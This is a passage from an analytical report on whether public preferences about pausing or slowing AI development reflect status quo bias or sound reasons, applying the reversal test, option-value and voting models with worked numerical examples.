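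The experiment was also about jobs and did not include the option to pause AI development. A forecast for 2026 might have sounded like hype in March 2024, but someone reading a similar forecast in late 2026 might take it much more seriously.

### What each attitude predicts

Each attitude predicts something that a belief in danger does not, but these studies rarely collected the data needed to check.

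| Explanation | What should happen if it matters | Evidence from these studies |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that AI is dangerous | People who think harm more likely want more restraint | A strong correlation in AIMS |
| Ambiguity aversion | Among people with the same best estimate, those who avoid unknown odds elsewhere prefer the policy whose odds seem known | None measured attitudes to unknown odds |
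| Status quo bias | A policy gains support when a survey presents it as already in force | None varied the existing policy |
| Omission bias | A policy gains support when it requires no action | None varied which policy required action |
| Loss aversion | Support changes when the same outcomes appear as losses instead of gains | None varied this wording |

Without such data, a strong reaction to a possible loss is easy to mistake for loss aversion. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his main concern about AI was job losses, including his own. He would have good reason to want slower development even if he weighed gains and losses equally.

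Lundgren and Tallberg's results offer a weak hint that loss aversion is not the main reason people want safety. People with high incomes, a good education and professional or managerial jobs favoured safety over innovation less strongly than people with none of these, by 8.5 points. In the bets that Chapman and his co-authors offered, loss aversion was more common among people with high cognitive ability, so if it were the main reason, one might expect the first group to favour safety more strongly. But education and income are poor substitutes for a measure of loss aversion, and professionals may just expect to gain more from AI.

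### The missing experiment

A direct test would copy the design of Samuelson and Zeckhauser's inheritance question, with AI policies in place of investments. All participants would read about the same two policies, continuing AI development and halting it, with the same possible outcomes. One group would be told that continuing was the existing policy, another that halting was, and a third would not be told the existing policy. The scenario would need to be set in an imaginary country, because few people in 2026 would believe that their own government had already halted AI development.

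The researchers would also vary what people know about the odds. Half of each group would read that experts agree on a 16 per cent chance of catastrophe if development continues. The other half would read that estimates range from 2 to 30 per cent, with an average of 16. In both cases, a halt would have a known result. This makes six groups, and the different theories predict different patterns:

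- If only beliefs about danger matter, all six groups should make much the same choices.
- Status quo bias should make each policy more popular when it is the existing one, even when the experts agree.
- The inertia rule predicts that the label matters only when the experts disagree.
- Ambiguity aversion should make the halt more popular when the experts disagree, including in the group that learned nothing about existing policy.

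To confirm the last of these, the researchers would need a separate measure of each person's attitude to ambiguity, such as choices between bags of coloured chips. People who avoid the bag with an unknown mix should be the ones who favour a halt more when experts disagree. The bets should include small chances of a loss, since a person's attitude to an unknown chance of winning may not predict their attitude to an unknown chance of disaster very well. Ideally, the researchers would ask about the bets some weeks before asking about AI, so that people don't try to make their answers match.

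The label itself could change people's beliefs, because they may assume that an existing policy has survived scrutiny, as Xiao and colleagues suggested about public budgets. To address this, researchers could add to the story that the last government chose between the two policies by drawing lots, and that switching now would cost nothing. After choosing, people should give their own estimate of the chance of catastrophe under each policy. If those estimates depend on the label, some of the apparent bias is a difference in belief. The estimates would also show whether people replaced the stated odds with their own, which seems quite likely given how little the forecasts affected people in Menon and Zhang's experiment.

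Two additions would cover the remaining attitudes. Some versions would separate status quo bias from omission bias by describing the existing law as about to expire, so that keeping it requires a vote and abandoning it requires no action. Other versions would change only how the outcomes are described. For example, some people would read that a halt delays a cure by two years, and others that continuing brings the cure two years sooner.

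If opinion is evenly split and the label has as large an effect as Samuelson and Zeckhauser found, the main experiment would need about 535 people per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between a policy labelled as existing and an unlabelled one. Testing whether the label matters only when experts disagree would take about twice as many per group, or some 6,400 people in all, which is less than half of Lundgren and Tallberg's sample. If the effect is half as large, the required samples would roughly quadruple.

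## Telling a bias from a good reason

An experiment like that could measure how much a label shifts a population's preferences, but no one could use it to find out whether their own preference is a mistake. Someone who wants AI development to continue as it is may just be attached to what exists, or may have a reason that would survive scrutiny. Philosophers have proposed a way to tell the two apart, and economists have identified several reasons for keeping an existing state that involve no bias.

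### The reversal test

In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) discuss people who think it would be bad to raise human intelligence, even with a safe and affordable medical treatment. Some worry, for example, that people would get bored more easily or invent more destructive weapons. Bostrom and Ord ask them whether it would be good to lower intelligence instead. Nearly all of them would presumably say no, which would commit them to the odd view that average intelligence happens to be at a level where a small change in either direction makes things worse.

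In general form, the test has four steps:

1. Take a proposal to change some quantity, which a person thinks would have bad consequences overall.
2. Ask the person about a change in the opposite direction.
3. If they think that would be bad too, ask why no change could improve on the present level.
4. If they have no good answer, suspect status quo bias.

A quantity that could take many values usually has only a few that are better than all their neighbours, so it would be a coincidence if the present value were one of them. Anyone who opposes both raising and lowering the quantity therefore has to explain why its present value is better than the values around it. Some people can do this. For example, making everyone four inches taller would bring no obvious benefit, and clothes, buildings and vehicles all fit people of today's height. People who would welcome the opposite change don't have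 to give such an explanation. The philosopher Michael Sandel, for instance, opposes giving parents more control over their children's genes, but he also seems to think that parents have too much influence already.

### Is today's speed the best one?

Someone who opposes slowing AI development should therefore say whether speeding it up would also be bad. If they would welcome faster progress, they pass the test. If not, they have to explain why the present speed is near the best. Someone who opposes speeding up should likewise say whether slowing down would also be bad. Amodei and Lifland pass easily because they want slower development, as do most people in the AP-NORC survey. The quarter or so of respondents who thought the speed was about right would need to explain why.

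A small extension of the running example shows how much they have to explain. Let *s* be speed as a multiple of today's, and suppose that the chance of catastrophe rises in step with it, from 8 per cent at half speed to 16 per cent at today's speed and 32 per cent at double. Suppose also that halving the speed costs *c* points in delayed benefits. If the cost of delay is proportional to the waiting time, then

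value = 100 − 16*s* − *c*(1/*s* − 1)

which is 84 at today's speed, as before. The best speed is the square root of *c*/16. It is half of today's speed if *c* is 4 and double if *c* is 64, and it lies within 10 per cent of today's speed only if *c* is between about 13 and 19. Calling the speed about right is therefore a fairly precise claim about two things that nobody can measure. (Small errors don't matter much, though. With *c* at 16, going 10 per cent too slowly loses only about 0.2 points, so it would be reasonable to leave a nearly correct speed alone.)

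I don't think the current speed of AI development can be defended by arguing that competition has found the right one. Bostrom and Ord accept a similar argument about the size of the human heart, because evolution would have weeded out hearts that were too big or too small. But they add that evolution selects for reproduction, not happiness. Competition likewise selects for whatever wins customers and investors, and a company that caused a catastrophe would bear only a tiny share of the harm.

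A better reason for thinking today's speed is about right is that going slower might let China catch up, while going faster would leave less time for safety work. Anyone who gives this reason still has to explain why the two dangers balance at today's speed and not at two-thirds of it. If Amodei is right that progress has sped up sharply since the summer of 2026, anyone who thought the speed was about right both before and after also has to explain why the best speed rose at the same time.

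The test is less useful for judging a complete halt. Bostrom and Ord concede that it is less conclusive for large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely to contain the best one. Someone can oppose both stopping AI development and doubling its speed simply because they believe the best speed is somewhere in between. The test is therefore a stronger challenge to people who reject every form of pacing than to people who reject a pause.

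The burden of explanation also depends on whether the question is how capable AI should be or how fast it should improve. If it is about capability, supporters of an open-ended halt have to explain why more capable AI would be bad but withdrawing the best of today's models wouldn't be good. If they oppose withdrawal, they are treating the capability of late 2026 as the best level. They could reply that today's models are the most capable ones that people can control, which is a claim about evidence and might be true. Supporters of a temporary pause have an easier answer, because they claim only that developers need more time before going beyond this level, not that it is the best.

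### The double reversal test

Bostrom and Ord's second test imagines a poison in the water supply that will cause everybody mild brain damage. Nobody can remove it, but scientists have a gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to compensate. Surely people should take the therapy. Many years later the poison is about to disappear, and everyone will become cleverer than people were before it arrived. It would be absurd to poison the water again to prevent this, but leaving the water alone leads to the same result as using the therapy when there had never been any poison. Anyone who would take the therapy and would not poison the water therefore has a strong reason to favour raising intelligence in the first place.

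The example separates two meanings of "status quo". Taking the therapy preserves the present level of intelligence, while leaving the water alone preserves whatever happens if nobody acts.

Suppose a chip shortage halves the speed of AI progress, and a government can restore the old speed by paying for AI systems that do research. These systems will remain when the shortage ends, and progress will then be twice as fast as it was before. Someone who thinks the government should pay for the systems, and should not slow progress to the old rate after the shortage, has accepted progress at twice today's speed, along with its risks and the disruption of adjusting to it. On Bostrom and Ord's reasoning, they have a strong prima facie case for doubling the speed now.

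The test also works in the other direction. Suppose AI-driven research doubles the speed of progress, and the government restores the old rate with a limit that halves the speed. Later the easy discoveries run out, and under the limit progress would fall to half the old rate. Someone who would impose the limit and still keep it at that point has the same kind of case for halving the speed today.

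It is also useful to ask the two questions separately, each starting from today's speed.

| Restore the speed after a shortage? | Slow it after a doubling? | What the answers suggest | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | A preference for faster progress | Whether the person underrates the danger |
| No | Yes | A preference for slower progress | Whether the person overrates the danger |
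| Yes | Yes | An attachment to today's rate | Whether today's rate is near the best, or change is costly |
| No | No | A reluctance to intervene | Whether intervening does harm, or the person has an omission bias |

The second question is no longer entirely hypothetical, and Amodei and Trump have in effect given opposite answers. Neither has had to say what he would do if a shortage halved the pace of AI development. Their answers would show whether they care about today's pace in particular.

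The double test is weaker for AI than for intelligence, because the cause of a change in speed may matter as well as its size. If AI systems do most of the research, people may understand the resulting models less well than if the same progress had come from better chips. A shortage would also give safety researchers extra years to prepare. A person could therefore oppose doubling the speed today and accept it after a shortage without contradicting themselves. Bostrom and Ord consider a similar reply to their own example, that people would have got used to the therapy while the poison hid its effects. They reasonably think this reply is too weak to matter there.

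Neither test detects ambiguity aversion. Someone who follows the worst-case rule and believes the odds are unknown only for fast progress will want to go slower whatever speed they start from, so they will pass both tests.

### The costs of changing over

The United States might be better off with metric units and still be right not to adopt them, because switching would be expensive. Bostrom and Ord accept this kind of reason, but warn that people easily exaggerate such costs, which they pay only once, while the benefits of a better system are permanent.

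A temporary pause is different because companies would have to stop and later restart, and the period of safety in between would end. Suppose someone puts *p*, the chance of catastrophe, at 0.25. In version one of the running example, continuing is then worth 75 to them and a pause 80. If stopping and restarting each subtract 3 points, the pause is worth only 74 and they should continue. If a halt were already in force, the loss from restarting would instead count in favour of keeping it.

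Continued development also requires adjustment. Schools, employers and regulators adapt to one generation of models and then have to adapt to the next, and a halt would spare them that. The burden of adjusting can therefore support either policy, depending on who would bear more of it.

In *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, Nebel (2015) imagines a genie who offers to move British traffic to the right-hand side of the road at no cost. The road signs reverse themselves, and drivers wake up with vivid memories of having always driven on the right. A similar genie for the AI debate could halt development while keeping every company solvent and every research team together. Someone who still refused the halt could not be doing so because of the cost or disruption of changing over.

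### Valuing what already exists

The philosopher G. A. Cohen thought that attachment to existing things can be right in itself. His *Rescuing conservatism* (2011) defends a bias towards keeping what is valuable, even when something more valuable could replace it. People can value a thing as the particular thing it is, or for their own relation to it, and not just for how much value it contains. He also suggests that people should accept some things as given instead of shaping everything to their own aims. *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a review of Cohen's essays in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, points out that the bias isn't absolute, so a large enough improvement can still justify a replacement.

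Nebel illustrates the idea with the Book of Job. God lets Satan destroy Job's family and later gives him ten more children. Even if the new children are just as good as the old ones, Job has reason to wish he had kept his first family.

If Cohen is right, some preferences that look like status quo bias are rational. Nebel uses "status quo bias" for any tendency to prefer something because it is the status quo, and argues that this tendency is sometimes fully rational. In this report, bias means favouring the existing state more than its merits justify. On that definition, Cohen's argument, if right, identifies an extra merit, and the preference isn't a bias. On either definition, a person who opposes both raising and lowering human intelligence can reply to Bostrom and Ord that each change would damage existing ways of life. Nebel calls this only a partial rescue, because the benefits of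 greater intelligence could still outweigh the damage.

With AI, this reason mostly counts against continued development. Advanced AI might displace many things that are valuable partly because of their history, such as crafts, professions and the practice of people making art for one another. The reason is strongest against anyone who would be content for better minds to replace humanity. It gives little support to the present speed of progress, which is hard to cherish as a particular thing, although people might cherish a tradition of free scientific research in that way.

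But existing people are valuable in this way too, and during a pause some of them will die of diseases that AI might have helped to cure. Nebel accepts that keeping the status quo sometimes means losing something valuable. A follower of Cohen who thinks AI is likely to save many people now alive, and unlikely to kill them, could want development to continue.

This attitude also supports a temporary pause less than a permanent halt. Suppose that advanced AI would destroy a treasured way of life even if it were safe, that a catastrophe would destroy it too, and that this loss counts for 10 points. Continuing is then worth 74 instead of 84, and a pause followed by a restart is worth 70 instead of 80, because the pause only delays the loss. Continuing still ranks higher unless people value the extra years highly or can use them to protect that way of life.

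*Against Conservatism About Value* objects that psychologists have shown people to be irrationally attached to the status quo, and that Cohen's principle turns this attachment into a theory. If so, the principle's intuitive appeal is poor evidence for it. The objection seems fair when the example is a familiar institution, but it is harder to believe that Job misses his first children because of status quo bias. Nebel explains what follows from the principle without offering a new argument for it, so it remains a disputed premise. Anyone who relies on it should at least be able to name the particular things they want to keep.

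### Waiting in order to learn

Another good reason to favour an existing state is that leaving it might be irreversible. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that delaying an irreversible decision can be the right choice even if acting now looks better on average. The value of what people learn by waiting is called quasi-option value. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of a forest that a country could clear for farming. If the country clears the forest now and later discovers that it held valuable genetic material, it can't get the forest back, whereas waiting keeps both options open.

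Suppose that in version one of the running example *p* is equally likely to be 0.02 or 0.30, and that a short pause would reveal which. If it is 0.02, developers resume and the result is worth 98. If it is 0.30, they stay paused, which is worth 80. The average is 89, compared with 84 for continuing immediately, so the short pause is worthwhile if the delay itself lowers the value by less than 5 points. This calculation uses only expected values, so unlike the worst-case reading of the precautionary principle, it doesn't depend on a dislike of unknown odds.

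The gain from waiting depends on learning something. If the pause had only a one in four chance of revealing the answer, waiting would be worth 1.25 points, and with no chance it would be worth nothing. The gain also depends on continued development being hard to undo. If developers could carry on and stop safely at the first sign of danger, they would learn just as much without a pause.

Pausing can also be hard to undo. The OECD describes the same problem in climate policy, where a country that acts early can't recover the money it spends, and a country that waits can't reverse the warming. With AI, a pause might be impossible to end early even if research showed the danger to be small. The dispute over whether a temporary pause would become permanent is about an extreme case of this. If the short pause loses 2 points, waiting is worthwhile only if the chance of getting stuck in this way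 is below one in three. The value of waiting therefore supports a pause only if continuing is harder to reverse than pausing and time brings knowledge.

There are few estimates of the value of waiting to learn. The OECD cites a study of forests in Costa Rica, in which this value justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about what forests are worth. In a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the chance to wait and learn was worth more than 75 per cent of what they would pay for the clean-up. Because the estimates vary so widely, an argument for pausing AI in order to learn more needs its own account of what researchers would find out and how soon.

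### When learning requires use

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) applies similar reasoning to AI adoption. In its model, society learns about the risks over time, and gradual adoption is best. If the technology's potential damage is proportional to the productivity it adds, faster growth in that productivity is a reason to adopt it more slowly.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, replies that this result depends on how people learn. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about harms over time whether or not anyone uses the technology, which Gans calls lab learning. The alternative is learning by doing, where people discover harms only by using AI. A summary of the argument in Economic Policy, *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, lists misinformation,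 disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess any other way.

The model has two periods. Full adoption brings a benefit *b* in each period, and if AI is harmful, it also does damage *d*, which is larger than *b*. The regulator initially puts the chance that AI is harmful at *μ*. If AI is harmful, the chance of finding out in the first period equals that period's adoption as a share of full adoption. The regulator multiplies second-period results by *δ*, a number below 1.

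If people can abandon AI after discovering harm, adopting it fully at once is worth

*b* − *μd* + *δ*(1 − *μ*)*b*

The first two terms are the expected result in the first period. The last is the benefit of carrying on if AI proves harmless. The total is positive if *μ* is below (1 + *δ*)*b* / (*d* + *δb*). (The 2024 draft prints a minus sign in the lower half of this fraction, but the formula for the total requires a plus.)

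Suppose *b* is 10, *d* is 40 and *δ* is 0.9. A regulator who expected to learn nothing would adopt AI only if *μ* were below 0.25. With learning by doing, the limit rises to about 0.39, because an initial loss is worth accepting in order to learn. The table shows the best first-period level of adoption for an optimist, who puts *μ* at 0.20, and a pessimist, who puts it at 0.27. It assumes that a laboratory would settle the question completely.

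| How people learn | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| They learn nothing | Optimist 100%, pessimist 0% | Optimist 100%, pessimist 0% |
| By using AI | Both 100% | Optimist 69%, pessimist 45% |
| In a laboratory | Optimist 100%, pessimist 0% | Both 0% |

If people can learn about AI only by using it, a pessimist gains nothing by waiting but can expect 5.77 from adopting it at once if adoption is reversible. If a laboratory can settle the question, waiting is the better choice and is worth 6.57. When adoption is irreversible and people learn by using AI, the prospect of learning leads the optimist to adopt less and the pessimist to adopt more.

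Gans has in mind harms such as job losses and misinformation, which people can survive and correct. Learning by doing does not help with a catastrophe that leaves nobody able to act on the lesson. The irreversible column applies to that danger, and even 45 per cent adoption could be disastrous, because the damage might not shrink in proportion to use.

Gans's model is also about using AI, while a pause would stop companies from building more capable AI. During a pause, people could keep adopting today's systems and learning from them, perhaps more easily than now because the systems would stop changing. Gans prefers small-scale experiments to a pause, as he argues in *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024). But his model supports continued development only if people can't learn about the next generation of systems from the current one, and can withdraw the new systems if they prove harmful.

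The model leaves out an intermediate case, in which researchers need to build a more capable system but nobody needs to release it. Amodei's 2023 argument against slowing down is an example. Here, learning is a reason to keep developing AI but delay selling it.

### Voters who don't know whether they would gain

An electorate can also favor the status quo even if none of its members is biased. In *Resistance to Reform*, Fernandez and Rodrik (1991) asked why governments so often fail to adopt reforms that would benefit most people. Their explanation requires only that some voters can't tell whether they will benefit.

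Imagine a country of 100 voters that has halted AI development and is voting on whether to restart it. Restarting would make 60 voters $1,000 a year better off and 40 voters $1,000 a year worse off, and everybody knows these totals. But only 40 of the winners know who they are. The other 60 voters are office workers, of whom 20 will gain and 40 will lose, and none of them can tell which group they will be in. On average, each office worker can expect to lose

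(40 × $1,000 − 20 × $1,000) / 60 = $333

All 60 vote against restarting, and the proposal fails by 60 votes to 40, although 60 people would have been glad of it afterwards. They know the odds, weigh gains and losses equally and have no attachment to the halt. (Fernandez and Rodrik use the same proportions in an example about a general economic reform.)

Uncertainty can also lead voters to accept a change that most of them will regret. In another of Fernandez and Rodrik's examples, 30 per cent of people gain a lot and 70 per cent lose a little, and everyone votes in favour because each has a positive expected gain. Over time, though, uncertainty still favours the status quo. Once the change takes effect, the losers find out who they are and can vote to reverse it. If voters reject a change, nobody learns who would have gained or lost, so they go on rejecting it.

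Fernandez and Rodrik point to trade reforms in Taiwan, South Korea, Chile and Turkey. Authoritarian governments imposed the reforms against the wishes of businesses, but once the reforms were in place, businesses became their strongest defenders.

The argument can support either AI policy, since the status quo could be continued development or a halt. But it probably does more to keep a halt in place, because during a halt nobody discovers who would have gained from more capable AI. If voters reject a pause and development continues, they find out whether it helps or harms them, and those who lose their jobs may vote differently next time. Polls suggest that uncertainty about who would gain or lose isn't reducing support for a slowdown much now.

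Compensation could in principle solve the problem. If each of the 60 winners paid $667 a year, the 40 losers would recover their full losses and the winners would still be $333 better off. Every office worker would then have a reason to vote for restarting. But after the restart the winners would know who they were, and with 60 votes out of 100 they could abolish the payments. Office workers who expected this would vote against restarting.
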